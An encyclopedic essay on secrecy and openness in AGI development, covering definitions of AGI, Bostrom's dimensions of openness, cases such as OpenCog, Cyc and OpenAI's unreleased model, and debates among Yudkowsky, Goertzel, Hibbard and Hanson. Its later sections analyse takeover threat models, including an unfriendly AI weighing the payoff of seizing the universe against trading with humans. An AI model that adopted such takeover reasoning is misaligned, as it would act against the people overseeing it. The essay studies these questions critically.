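# Secret and closed AGI projects and the norms of openness in AI research

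## What open, closed and secret mean for an AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can handle nearly any intellectual task a capable person can. The people trying to build it have long disagreed about how much of their work to share. Some publish code and ideas as they go, while others keep both inside the organisation, either to make money from them or because they fear what outsiders would do with them. They argue over who gets to use such a system and whether its builders will have time to make it safe. Both sides use the words "open", "closed" and "secret" loosely, so two people who favour "openness" may want different things published.

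### What counts as AGI

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. It contrasts AGI with Deep Blue, which could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but at almost nothing else. The definition sets no level of skill. The journalist George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that generality and skill are separate, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

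Most definitions now in use do set a level, but they differ on where. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether a system can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They split cognition into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. By their scoring, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 27 per cent and GPT-5, two years later, 57 per cent, with zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet the first standard but not the second, since a well-educated adult does not know how to do most people's jobs. Some researchers would drop the comparison with humans altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable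 Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is itself not general in any meaningful way.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". Neither named a test for AGI. The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that no generally accepted test exists.

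The human-centred definitions all describe a system that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, which is exact enough for the argument about secrecy. (A *superintelligence* goes well beyond the human level.) But because the definitions are vague, a developer with a generous definition can announce AGI early, and one with a strict definition can keep a very strong system secret and truthfully deny having AGI.

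### Closed projects and secret projects

A project is *closed* if the public knows that it exists and at least roughly what it is for, but its developers withhold its code, methods or models. A project is *secret* if its developers conceal that it exists, what they are trying to build, or how capable its systems have become. A publicly known company can therefore run a secret project if nobody outside the company knows that it is working on AGI.

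Most commercial software is closed in this sense, but very little of it is secret. Outsiders can at least count closed projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, about half of which published open-source code. They could sort the other half by country, size and stated goals because those projects had made some information about themselves public. But the researchers used only openly published information and searched mainly in English, so they call 72 a lower bound. They found nine projects with military connections, mostly for basic research, and no major strategic military programme. Such a search would not have found a classified programme, so the results are weak evidence that none existed.

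The same search found many organisations that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it. The researchers counted these separately. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether such a group is bluffing or hiding its work.

A project may also be secret from the public but known to its investors, or secret from rivals but known to a government. The arguments for and against secrecy depend on who knows about the project.

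### Openness by degrees

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes openness as a vector, meaning a set of separate quantities that can each be high or low. He uses "openness" without qualification to mean releasing all relevant source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and insights. By that measure, the big companies of the time were fairly open. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released the code. Bostrom points out that a lab could go further by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its offices, so that outsiders could listen to research meetings or join in.

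He takes up six dimensions and does not reach the same verdict on all of them.

| Dimension | What an outsider gets | Bostrom's view of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Algorithms, findings, an account of how the methods work | Good in the near term; close to the arrival of advanced AI it tightens the race |
| Source code | Programs to run and alter | As for science |
| Data | The examples from which a system learns | Much like code, with users' privacy to protect as well |
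| Safety techniques | Known risks and ways of controlling the system | Good, provided it does not give away too much else |
| Capabilities | What the systems can do now and what the developers expect next | Mixed: society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals | The project's values, plans and governance | Generally welcome |

Bostrom's list leaves out model weights, which anyone drawing it up today would put near the top. Weights are the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the system performs well. Bostrom expected that once everybody had the same code, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, which are what training uses to produce the weights. Somebody who obtains only the code of a modern system still has to gather the data and pay for the training, which very few organisations can afford for the strongest models.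 If they can download the weights, they can skip both steps and run the model, or retrain it for a new purpose, on rented hardware.

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download, though its developers may still keep the training data and much of the method secret. Developers can instead keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Customers can then use the model and test its abilities, but they cannot download its weights.

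The dimensions are not wholly independent. Rivals can learn from a convincing demonstration that a new capability is possible, even if it reveals no code. Still, developers can deliberately become more open on one dimension and less open on another. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research at the time but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing safety and policy work would become more important. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna called this kind of mixture "clopen", the mathematical term for a set that is both closed and open, and asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which should be closed.

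### Four cases

OpenCog, a long-running attempt to build AGI, comes closest to full openness. It grew out of code that a company called Novamente released in 2008, according to LittleSis' *OpenCog Foundation*. Open Hub, a directory of open-source software, lists its licence as the GNU Affero General Public License, which lets anyone use the code commercially, alter it and pass it on, so long as they disclose the source. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes the algorithms, data structures and mathematical ideas behind the project's newer version, which was then still unfinished. The project's goals are also public, and anyone can check its capabilities by running the program. However, the licence requires disclosure only from people who distribute an altered version or offer it to others over a network. A group that alters the code and keeps it in-house doesn't have to publish anything, so a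 secret project can build on an open one.

Cyc is harder to classify. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements from which a machine could reason, and its existence and purpose were never secret. His company, Cycorp, kept much of the rest private, which was among the complaints that the economist Robin Hanson listed in 2008 while defending the project (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). But the company did release a subset, OpenCyc. De Oliveira (2006), announcing version 1.0 for Cycorp, said that it included the entire Cyc ontology, with hundreds of thousands of terms and millions of assertions relating them, and was free even for commercial use. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, by Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, gives examples from ResearchCyc, a separate edition with further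 content. The code of the inference engine, which does the reasoning, stayed proprietary, according to the Wikipedia article on Cyc as mirrored at Knowledge (XXG).

Cyc was open about its goals and partly open about its data and science, but its central code was closed. This partial openness was useful to other researchers. The Northwestern University group behind *NextKB* used Cyc's contents for decades with its own reasoning engine. But Cycorp could also end this openness, and by 2017 it had discontinued OpenCyc.

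The best-known example of a start-up that hides its aims is imaginary. In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to picture a firm called UberTool, which builds tools that help it build better tools. It sells a few minor patents but keeps the main improvements to itself, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson doubted that any such plan would work, and he did not say what UberTool tells the public. If it presented itself as an ordinary toolmaker, its existence would be public, as would the small part of its science covered by the patents, but it would hide everything that might alert anybody. The word "closed" would not capture this, because customers and regulators would know the company but have no reason to ask about the project.

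The last case is a company that sells well-known products while it uses stronger models that it has not released. OpenAI became such a company in September 2026. According to the AGI Society, within days of the claims that Astra was AGI, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and said that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated it. Outsiders had tested Astra themselves, but they knew the stronger model only through this one proposed proof. OpenAI's goals are public, although they have changed. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from the chief executive, Sam Altman, that contain less about AGI than the charter did. OpenAI keeps Astra's code, weights and training data inside the company.

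Astra is closed. The internal model was secret because its true capabilities were hidden, and it became closed when the company announced it without releasing code or weights. The AGI Society draws a narrower lesson from the episode, that one system's capabilities do not prove what another can do. Similarly, a company's best public product shows only the minimum the company can do, and it may be capable of much more.

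### Singletons

Much of the worry about secret projects is that one of them might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Writers often call the result a *singleton*, a term Bostrom (2005) introduced in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

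A singleton need not be a tyranny. A world dictatorship would qualify, but Bostrom gives a democratic world republic as another example. A federation of all the world's states, with an elected parliament, would be a singleton if it could reliably stop any member from arming against it and its rulings on borders and taxes held everywhere, even if its members kept their own languages, laws and quarrels. The United Nations is not one, because it cannot make its strongest members obey. A singleton also doesn't have to be a government. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would count, and so would a self-enforcing moral code that spread everywhere.

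All of these could solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races, that separate powers may be unable to solve. They also share a danger, because a singleton that goes bad has no neighbours that could outcompete it, intervene or take in people who leave, as a bad state does. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the formation of a singleton from the capture of the future by a small group. He thinks greater openness would probably make both less likely, but a person could consistently hope for a singleton and fear capture by a small group.

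### The control problem and the political problem

Bostrom judges openness by its effect on two problems. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The *political problem* is how to ensure that the people or institutions empowered by such AI use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other. A perfectly controlled AI in the hands of a would-be dictator would be a political disaster because it would do what he wanted. If the engineers fail to solve the control problem, it hardly matters how decent or accountable their employers are, since the system will not do what any of them want.

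Secrecy can help with the control problem while making the political problem worse. A project well ahead of rivals who lack its code can stop and spend months on testing. The same lead also leaves a few people with a system that nobody else can match or check. But secrecy hinders control too, because outside experts cannot help make a system safe if they have never seen it.

Much depends on which dimensions a project closes. Rivals need code, and today weights, to catch up. A government or a worried public mostly needs other information to prepare or object. Bostrom notes that the openness relevant to foresight concerns capabilities, goals and plans rather than technical detail. A closed project can in principle publish that information while withholding its code and weights, although even news of capabilities may spur rivals on. A secret project, by definition, withholds at least part of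 what outsiders would need to hold it to account.

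## How AGI developers argued about openness around 2008

In July 2001, a mailing-list member using the name Reason asked the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) why it had no project on SourceForge, a website where programmers shared open-source code. SIAI was a year-old nonprofit that hoped to build a machine smarter than any human. Reason had noticed that many programmers on SourceForge were interested in AI, and asked whether ten or twenty of them could usefully help in their spare time, or whether opening up the work would damage the institute's mission.

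Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at SIAI, replied in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* (2001) that SIAI might open-source some of its programming tools, but that the AI itself did not seem suited to it. He argued that open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building, as Linux programmers did because they had earlier versions of Unix to follow. He added that volunteers are hard to attract without running code that does something interesting, and that an AI might take an enormous amount of programming before it did anything at all. Volunteers also work remotely and are only loosely coordinated, he wrote, while an AI would probably need a very close-knit team, especially in its early stages.

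All of this is about getting the program written. Reason had asked outright whether openness could do harm, but Yudkowsky did not mention dangerous code or careless users. He almost certainly knew about the danger, since people who wrote to him that year were already distinguishing *Friendly AI*, meaning an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, from the unfriendly kind. But he did not give it as his reason for keeping the work private.

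Two years earlier, in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky had planned the opposite. He wanted to reach the "Singularity", by which he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, through a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can repeatedly redesign itself, using its improved abilities each time. He wanted one by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would soon be able to wipe out humanity. He thought such a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to write, so he wanted volunteers to develop the core of the program as open source. He reasoned that every brilliant new idea strains a closed project's budget but attracts more programmers to an open one. He complained that nobody could get at the code of Eurisko, an earlier program by Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, and wrote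 that a thousand programmers would be playing with it if they could.

He therefore favoured openness for its speed. After SIAI's founding in July 2000, he added a note saying that the institute no longer planned to use an open-source method and that a private team would design the seed AI. He now thought the job might take fewer resources than he had supposed, and he kept the open plan as a fallback in case it turned out harder. Both decisions depended on how much labour he thought a seed AI needed. In the 1999 plan he cited *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Eric Raymond's essay on open-source programming, for the claim that users contribute good designs as well as labour. He cited Raymond again in 2001, saying that reading him had changed his mind.

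Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems himself, thought the private approach would fail. In April 2001 he urged Yudkowsky to publish all his notes, in enough detail for somebody else to build the system. Arctic Fox (2001), quoting him in a reply headed *Making HAL Your Pal*, pointed him to SL4, a mailing list whose members had recently been discussing an open-source seed AI. Tymes held that anyone who keeps a complex design in his own head will never finish it and will overrate how well organised it is. As an example, he said he had once posted some calculations for a plasma engine and noticed the mistakes only afterwards. As far as he knew, nobody else ever found them, so his example supports writing ideas down but gives little support for expecting strangers to check them.

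### Novamente and the AGI community

Ben Goertzel's company Novamente kept its work closed for more ordinary reasons. It succeeded Webmind, which had employed up to 45 people on an AI project before running out of money in April 2001. Goertzel's 2002 post to SL4, *New Novamente team members sought*, described a team of eight in Albuquerque, New York and Brazil who split their time between AGI and data-mining products that might bring in money. They had written about a fifth of the program. The design was in an unpublished 300-page manuscript.

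Goertzel told the list that his project was not open source. He thought investors were more likely to fund it if the code stayed proprietary, since open source made them nervous. The team also lacked the time to manage volunteers. Ownership mattered too, because he had no money for salaries and offered new members shares in the company that owned the code. Anyone who wanted to read the design had to sign a nondisclosure agreement first. But he said a large enough sum could probably persuade the team to open the project up.

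Safety is not among these reasons, which is odd because Goertzel expected the finished program to be a seed AI that could start a *hard takeoff*, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman intelligence too fast for outsiders to react. If he was right, whether to release the code was one of the more important decisions anyone could make, and he was prepared to base it on funding. He may have thought the question could wait, since most of the program was still unwritten.

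Goertzel acknowledged that nobody outside the project knew enough to judge the design, including former Webmind staff, because the team had rethought it so thoroughly since then. Several people had tried to join during the previous year, but only one had partly succeeded. Goertzel attributed this to the difficulty of the ideas, the lack of pay and the closeness of a team that had worked together for four years. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to need a team like that, but it also meant that very few people could have noticed if Novamente had gone wrong.

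These developers struggled to interest anyone in their work, so secrecy was hardly their main worry. In a 2004 appeal for volunteers, *Artificial General Intelligence Research – Help Wanted*, Novamente complained that the attempt to build AGI had no support from society, computer scientists, or even the AI community. Most AI researchers had long since turned to narrower problems. Those who still wanted to build a general intelligence kept in touch through mailing lists such as SL4 and an AGI list, and a few met at a small workshop in Bethesda in 2006.

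The first full conference on AGI, AGI-08, took place in Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. In the call for papers that Goertzel (2007) sent to SL4, the organisers promised to make all accepted papers freely available online. The programme committee included Lenat, people from IBM and Intel, and many academics. AGI-08 accepted 49 papers. So the field published much of its science, even where a company kept its code private. Novamente's staff, who had asked newcomers to sign a nondisclosure agreement six years earlier, were among the most frequent contributors.

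*AGI – Artificial General Intelligence*, an online catalogue dated 2009, describes projects with varying degrees of openness. Pei Wang, one of the conference organisers, released an implementation of his reasoning system NARS as open source. Nick Cassimatis published papers about his PolyScheme system without its source code. Jeff Hawkins's firm Numenta was selling its technology. Yan King Yin was attempting a project the compiler calls "semi-open, semi-closed". The compiler rated OpenCog the most advanced of the open-source systems but complained of its "many warts and serious architectural failings". It would have been hard to judge Novamente's code in the same way because it was unpublished.

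### OpenCog

OpenCog was a change of policy for SIAI and Novamente, which together provided its first money. Emerson (2008), SIAI's executive director, announced the project in *February 2008 Update*. Goertzel, who had become SIAI's director of research, led it with David Hart, the institute's director of open-source projects. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, SIAI began paying a full-time programmer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time one, Joel Pitt, in January 2008. Novamente mainly contributed staff. Google paid eleven students to work on the software and related projects that summer.

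The founders wanted to give researchers a common platform, so that programs written by different people could run together and perhaps achieve more than any of them could alone. In the long term, they wanted to speed up the arrival of beneficial AGI, and they considered tools and protocols for AGI safety part of that goal. Goertzel had said in 2002 that he might open his code for enough money, and SIAI was now providing some funding.

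The plan also addressed some of Yudkowsky's 2001 objections to open source. Volunteers would not have to start from scratch, because Novamente had years of code to hand over. They could also work independently, since the framework accepted plug-in algorithms. But they still did not know how to build a general intelligence, and dividing the work among them would not solve that problem.

In a passage on safety in his announcement, Emerson wrote that early versions of OpenCog would fall extremely short of AGI, so the deeper ethical questions would come up in practice only later. He cited Bill Hibbard's view that a broad community could oversee a project in ways a small, insular team could not, and he admitted "obvious risks" as the system grew more intelligent. His position was reasonable for the early code, since nobody was likely to do much harm with a half-finished research framework. But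 it made safety depend on somebody stopping public releases at the right moment, and Emerson did not say what level of ability would be too much to release or who would decide. Stopping after a capable version was public would be too late, because people would already have copies.

OpenCog got modest but useful help from openness in its first year. Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reports that one student helped port the software to the Mac. Bhavesh Sanghvi wrote a graphical interface for OpenBiomind, a sister project for analysing biological data, and Paul Cao added a machine-learning method that seemed to do well on real datasets. About thirty people came to a developers' meeting in California in October. A company short of money would have had to go without this labour, though it doesn't show whether volunteers could build an AGI.

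The developers had released their code but soon disagreed about how open everything else should be. In October 2008 Hart asked colleagues to continue a technical discussion only on the developers' mailing list. Vepstas (2008), a contributor who thought this list was private, objected that an open-source project should hold its conversations in the open. That month, in a message Goertzel replied to, another contributor described a clash between programmers who were used to showing all their mistakes and company developers who wanted the public to see only their best work.

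### Hibbard's case for open source

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the fullest argument for openness at AGI-08, in a workshop on the social and ethical implications of AGI where Hart and Goertzel also presented OpenCog. His paper *Open Source AI* starts from the prediction that machines far more intelligent than people will arrive during this century and do every job better than we can. Under existing laws, they would make their owners rich and leave everybody else without work. People would be able to buy extra intelligence, and those who could not afford it would eventually be unable to follow political debate. Hibbard was at least as worried that a small group of people would use AI to rule the rest as he was about machines turning on humanity, the usual concern of writers on AI.

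Hibbard argues first that experts in a specialised society constantly act on other people's behalf, as officials do for voters and executives for shareholders, and can serve themselves instead. The usual protection is transparency, which lets the people they represent see what they decide and in what circumstances. He argues that AI will affect everybody, so its designers and funders are acting on behalf of all humanity "whether they like it or not", and that with so much at stake, the temptation to cheat will be intense. He wants law and public opinion to recognise designers as humanity's agents, and concludes that transparency must then include an open-source design.

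The last step of Hibbard's argument is weak. Shareholders in a car company can inspect its accounts, but nobody thinks they need the engine drawings to keep its managers honest. Hibbard would have to explain why AI is different. Perhaps the best answer he could give is that self-dealing could be built into the program itself, for instance as a goal of obeying its owners at everyone else's expense, and no annual report would reveal that. This is a good reason to let somebody trustworthy inspect the design, but a weaker reason to give everyone a copy. The argument also depends on a change in the law, which would not bind designers in other countries.

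Hibbard next argues that openness would help catch mistakes in an AI's design. Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that could be proved to remain friendly to humans however much it changed itself. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard rejects this distinction, arguing that intentions exist in a physical machine, so a guarantee about them is also a guarantee about the physical world. If no such guarantee is possible, he says, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in the design.

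Hibbard is right that no proof can rule out a hardware fault, but engineers can still prove useful things about programs by assuming that the hardware works. A proof that an AI's goals survive its own modifications, given working hardware, would be a major advance, and Hibbard's objection does not show that it is impossible. His argument for openness does not depend on its being impossible. He adds that even if somebody produced a proof, proofs often contain errors, and outsiders would have to check both the mathematics and whether the actual program met its conditions. This assumes that competent people will look and can recognise a flaw. Whether large numbers of reviewers find more errors is an empirical question, and publication alone does not guarantee any reviewers, as Tymes's plasma engine illustrates.

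Hibbard also expects openness to improve the strenuous public debate needed to change the law. He thinks open designs would make the debate more cooperative, because people would know that they and the experts they trust had a part in the decision. He bases this on his own experience of releasing Vis5D, a program for displaying data in three dimensions, as open source in 1989, and two other programs later. His fears about doing so never came true, and the users' generosity surprised him. By contrast, a proprietary system in his university department led to mistrust and technical trouble. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. The software also offered very little to anyone with bad intentions, so we can learn little from its users' behavior about how people would act with code that could make them rich or dominant.

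Hibbard also discusses SIAI here, calling its position "puzzling". Its long-time leader (Yudkowsky) had expressed contempt for public opinion and politics, yet insisted that every AI must meet strict constraints if humanity was to avoid disaster. Hibbard asked who would enforce the constraints if governments did not, and whether SIAI intended to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. He also asked why people who thought so little of public opinion would put so much effort into publicity, including a series of public conferences called the Singularity Summits.

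Yudkowsky's earlier writing gave grounds for the question. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he hoped politicians would not interfere, and said his supporters should be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. He thought certain laws might force the open-source project to move to Australia or even China. By 2001 he had called much of that plan obsolete, so it is not good evidence of what SIAI intended in 2008. It does show that someone could favour open code and still want to keep the government and most of the public out of the matter, a combination Hibbard's political argument leaves out.

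Hibbard acknowledged that SIAI was changing, since it had appointed Goertzel and was now sponsoring an open-source project. But SIAI had two research programmes that had little to do with each other, which makes it hard to identify a single SIAI policy on openness in 2008. Goertzel later recalled that as director of research he never directed anything there except OpenCog.

One objection to an open design is that malicious or incompetent people could use it to build harmful AIs. Hibbard answers that better people must build AI first, and that their "good guy" AIs must then stop the "bad guy" ones. He thinks the better people are likely to win because liberal democracies lead in science, and so will probably build AI first, and because democratic governments control more technological resources than any other institution. If citizens are well informed, he expects their governments to use those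 resources for everyone's benefit, and to win even though their rivals can read the same design.

For this to work, governments must have time to act. Hibbard therefore rejects the hard takeoff, at least in its sudden form. He expects gradual progress up to human level, so that by then people will have lived with voice interfaces and household robots for years and begun a serious political debate. He thinks the explosive stage might still be years or decades away after that, since brains need time to learn by interacting with the world. Most of the paper depends on this premise. If an AI could go from human level to overwhelming power in a week, whoever finished first would win. A rival with fewer resources might finish first by skipping the safety work and using an open design, and neither legislators nor volunteer reviewers would have time to intervene. Later in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky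 argued at length about whether such a leap was likely.

Gradual progress does not fully answer the objection, because a bad actor could do harm without winning the race. Hibbard relies on the stronger AIs to stop the weaker ones, which assumes that defence is easier than attack. Under this plan, people would also not be free to build whatever they liked from the open design, because someone would have to decide which AIs counted as bad. Hibbard trusts an informed democracy to decide.

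Finally, he grants that humanity has arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but he thinks AI is different because those who keep it secret have more to gain by using it. A government that uses nuclear weapons destroys productive capacity and loses legitimacy, so it has good reason to hold back, whereas an elite that uses AI selfishly loses no productive capacity and becomes more powerful. AI can also be used to stop others from developing AI, which is much less true of a bomb.

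This is a good argument against trusting a small group with a secret AI, but a weaker one for publication, because governments kept bomb designs secret largely to prevent other people from building bombs. That reason still applies if a terrorist or a careless student could do great damage with a published AI design, however badly the people who hold the secret might behave. Hibbard has shown that secrecy about AI has a drawback that secrecy about weapons mostly lacks. To show that this drawback outweighs the benefit, he still needs his earlier claim that good AIs can contain bad ones.

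### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

By 2010 SIAI and OpenCog had drifted apart. The comments on Goertzel's blog had filled up with people influenced by the institute, some of whom hoped that OpenCog would fail. He replied at length that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010), which says that the relationship diminished after Michael Vassar replaced Emerson as leader of SIAI. The institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up his title but stayed on as an adviser.

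He uses the name "Scary Idea" for the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or nearly so, will very probably cause human extinction. He had not found the argument written down, so he reconstructed it. In his version, few possible minds are friendly to humans, and human values are so complex and fragile that an AI with roughly the right ones may soon drift away from them. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it. If the takeoff starts from a design not proven safe, it will probably produce a superhuman AI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

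As Goertzel points out, anybody who fully accepts the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish papers on how to build AGI. This is a much more demanding reason for secrecy than Goertzel or Yudkowsky had given in 2001–2. They had withheld code because investors were nervous, a reason that a generous investor could remove, but the Scary Idea is a reason to withhold the theory too, from everybody, until the safety problem is solved. Yudkowsky seems to have acted on something like it. In a 2011 discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, one commenter wrote that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building AGI. The commenter saw SIAI's "policies of secrecy", along with trouble in recruiting, as a large part of why the institute had so little research to show.

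Goertzel also had difficulty judging SIAI's work from outside. His AGI design GOLEM would need far too much computing power to build, but he claimed it came closer to provable friendliness than anything SIAI had produced. He had to add that he could speak only for the work SIAI had made public. He had put others in the same position in 2002, when nobody outside Novamente could assess its design.

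He accepts that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity, but finds most of the argument unproven. He regards human values as fairly robust, since they have changed many times and already take many forms. He thinks a hard takeoff is possible, but very unlikely before some system has obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expects progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He also doubts that anyone could supply the proof. It would depend on current physics, which might change, and on an exact definition of "friendliness", which nobody has. A practical AGI would probably also have to be somewhat unpredictable. If the proof is impossible, requiring it before publication would prevent publication altogether.

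Goertzel would rather have researchers build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. He hopes the results will lead to a real theory of how AGIs behave. Humanity could then decide together whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to keep watch over dangerous technologies. He calls this working "carefully and openly". The plan requires openness about what the systems can do, though not necessarily about their code.

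In the post, Goertzel says he worries much more about nasty people using early AGIs for massive destruction than about speculative events like a hard takeoff. He also thinks they might use those early systems to hurry to build a superhuman one. Publishing code increases these dangers most, but he says only that people must think hard about them and protect against them as necessary. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt conceded that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI, but denied that the only choices were to hold back development or rush ahead recklessly. Goertzel and Hibbard were still defending open AI together in articles published in 2016.

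The two sides disagreed about openness partly because they disagreed about whether it was safe to experiment with early AGI. Goertzel wanted to settle the argument by experiment, as scientists usually do. People who held the Scary Idea wanted to prevent such experiments because they thought an early AGI might undergo a hard takeoff while researchers were still studying it. Publishing the results would let everyone learn from them if Goertzel was right, but it would help other people repeat the mistake if his opponents were right.

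## Whether one group could come to dominate

A hard takeoff would affect people who had nothing to do with the research, because whoever controlled the resulting AI might also control them. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared, about how likely this was. They said little about whether to publish code, but the case for openness depends heavily on which of them was right. A project's secrets would matter much more if it could overpower the rest of the world, because everyone outside it would then have a strong reason to want its discoveries as it made them.

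Hanson looked for a real person who had tried something like his imagined UberTool and chose Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that his team use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team was as well placed as any to pull far ahead of its competitors, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

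According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead grows when past wins make the next win easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when competitors buy from each other, share standards or leak information. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason the pioneers of farming and industry had not wiped out everyone else, and he advised anyone who feared domination to encourage the conditions that shrink leads.

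Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added how quickly a competitor can turn its output into further improvements. A team like Engelbart's still had to buy chips and electricity from companies whose products it could not improve. To explore what would happen if a group no longer needed suppliers, Yudkowsky imagined states that already had extremely fast computers racing to make software copies of human researchers. If the copies thought ten thousand times faster than people, a state with a one-day lead would get some 27 years of research done before its rivals started. He did not expect this to happen, since he thought an unfriendly AI would probably end the world first. He used the example to argue that races become less stable as the competitors become more self-sufficient.

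### "Total tech wars"

Hanson replied on 29 November with a post called "Total Tech Wars". He argued that people can describe almost any new technology as a war, because it will benefit some people more than others. If they believe the other side will accept only total victory, they may refuse to cooperate with it or share the technology, and tolerate little dissent at home. Their belief then comes true, because their opponents have to fight back. Hanson accepted that one group might make a sudden breakthrough and become enormously rich, but he argued that winners in business rarely hurt others much, since they live under a system of peace and property. He wanted a good reason to think AI would be different, and he asked people not to talk carelessly as though it were. Governments, he wrote, had wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overrated the advantage of coming first.

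On this view, a project that announces a plan to take over the world does harm even if the plan is hopeless. Hanson compared such a project to a person who shows that he means to squash an ant and greatly underestimates what the ant can do to him. He wrote that most people who thought the project could succeed would treat the announcement as an act of war, however kind the AI was going to be. This also gives a project with such a plan a strong reason to hide it.

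Yudkowsky thought "total war" was an unfair description of someone who was writing a computer program and had not attacked anyone. He preferred "winner-take-all", meaning a technology whose first holder tends to gain the option of becoming a singleton. Whether that option exists depends on the technology, not on how people talk about it. The first holder might not use the option, and Yudkowsky thought some possible AIs would leave people alone.

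Yudkowsky expected an unfriendly AI to try to take over. He gave such an AI a payoff of 10 for sharing technology and trading with humans and 1,000 for taking over the universe, and said it would obviously choose the 1,000. This leaves out the chance that the attempt would fail. But if failure is worth nothing to the AI, a takeover is still the better bet whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. An AI with modest wants would be safer, because if trade gave it 10 and the universe only 12, it would need a better than 83 per cent chance of success. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on the AI having goals that it can always serve better with more resources. Hanson agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but he complained that Yudkowsky had not defined "unfriendly".

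### Three landscapes

Yudkowsky then described three ways a technology might develop. In a smooth landscape, no project gets far enough ahead to dominate, even if they all keep their work secret. In a steep landscape, a project can dominate through compound growth if nobody shares, but sharing prevents this because the leader then makes only a small part of the progress. In a landscape with cliffs, somebody makes a discovery so large that they could take over, even if everyone had shared their work until then. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs.

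An invented example shows how sharing works in the steep case. Two projects start level, but one improves its capability by 20 per cent a month and the other by 10 per cent. After 24 months the faster project is about 80 times as capable as at the start and the slower one about 10 times, so the gap between them is eightfold:

(1.20 ÷ 1.10)^24 ≈ 8

If each group had published its improvements immediately and the other could use them, both would have grown at the same rate and stayed level. If one had started 30 per cent ahead, it would still be 30 per cent ahead.

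If one project finds a method that makes its system ten times as capable after two years of full sharing, and keeps it secret, it immediately gains a tenfold lead. That is more than the faster project gained in two years of keeping everything private. The earlier sharing doesn't protect the rival, and it helped the discoverer, which has two years of the rival's work to build on. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a project could leave a sharing agreement and keep reading what everyone else published. To prevent this, the members would need a way to check on each other, and he mentioned source code inspection and continuous monitoring as possibilities.

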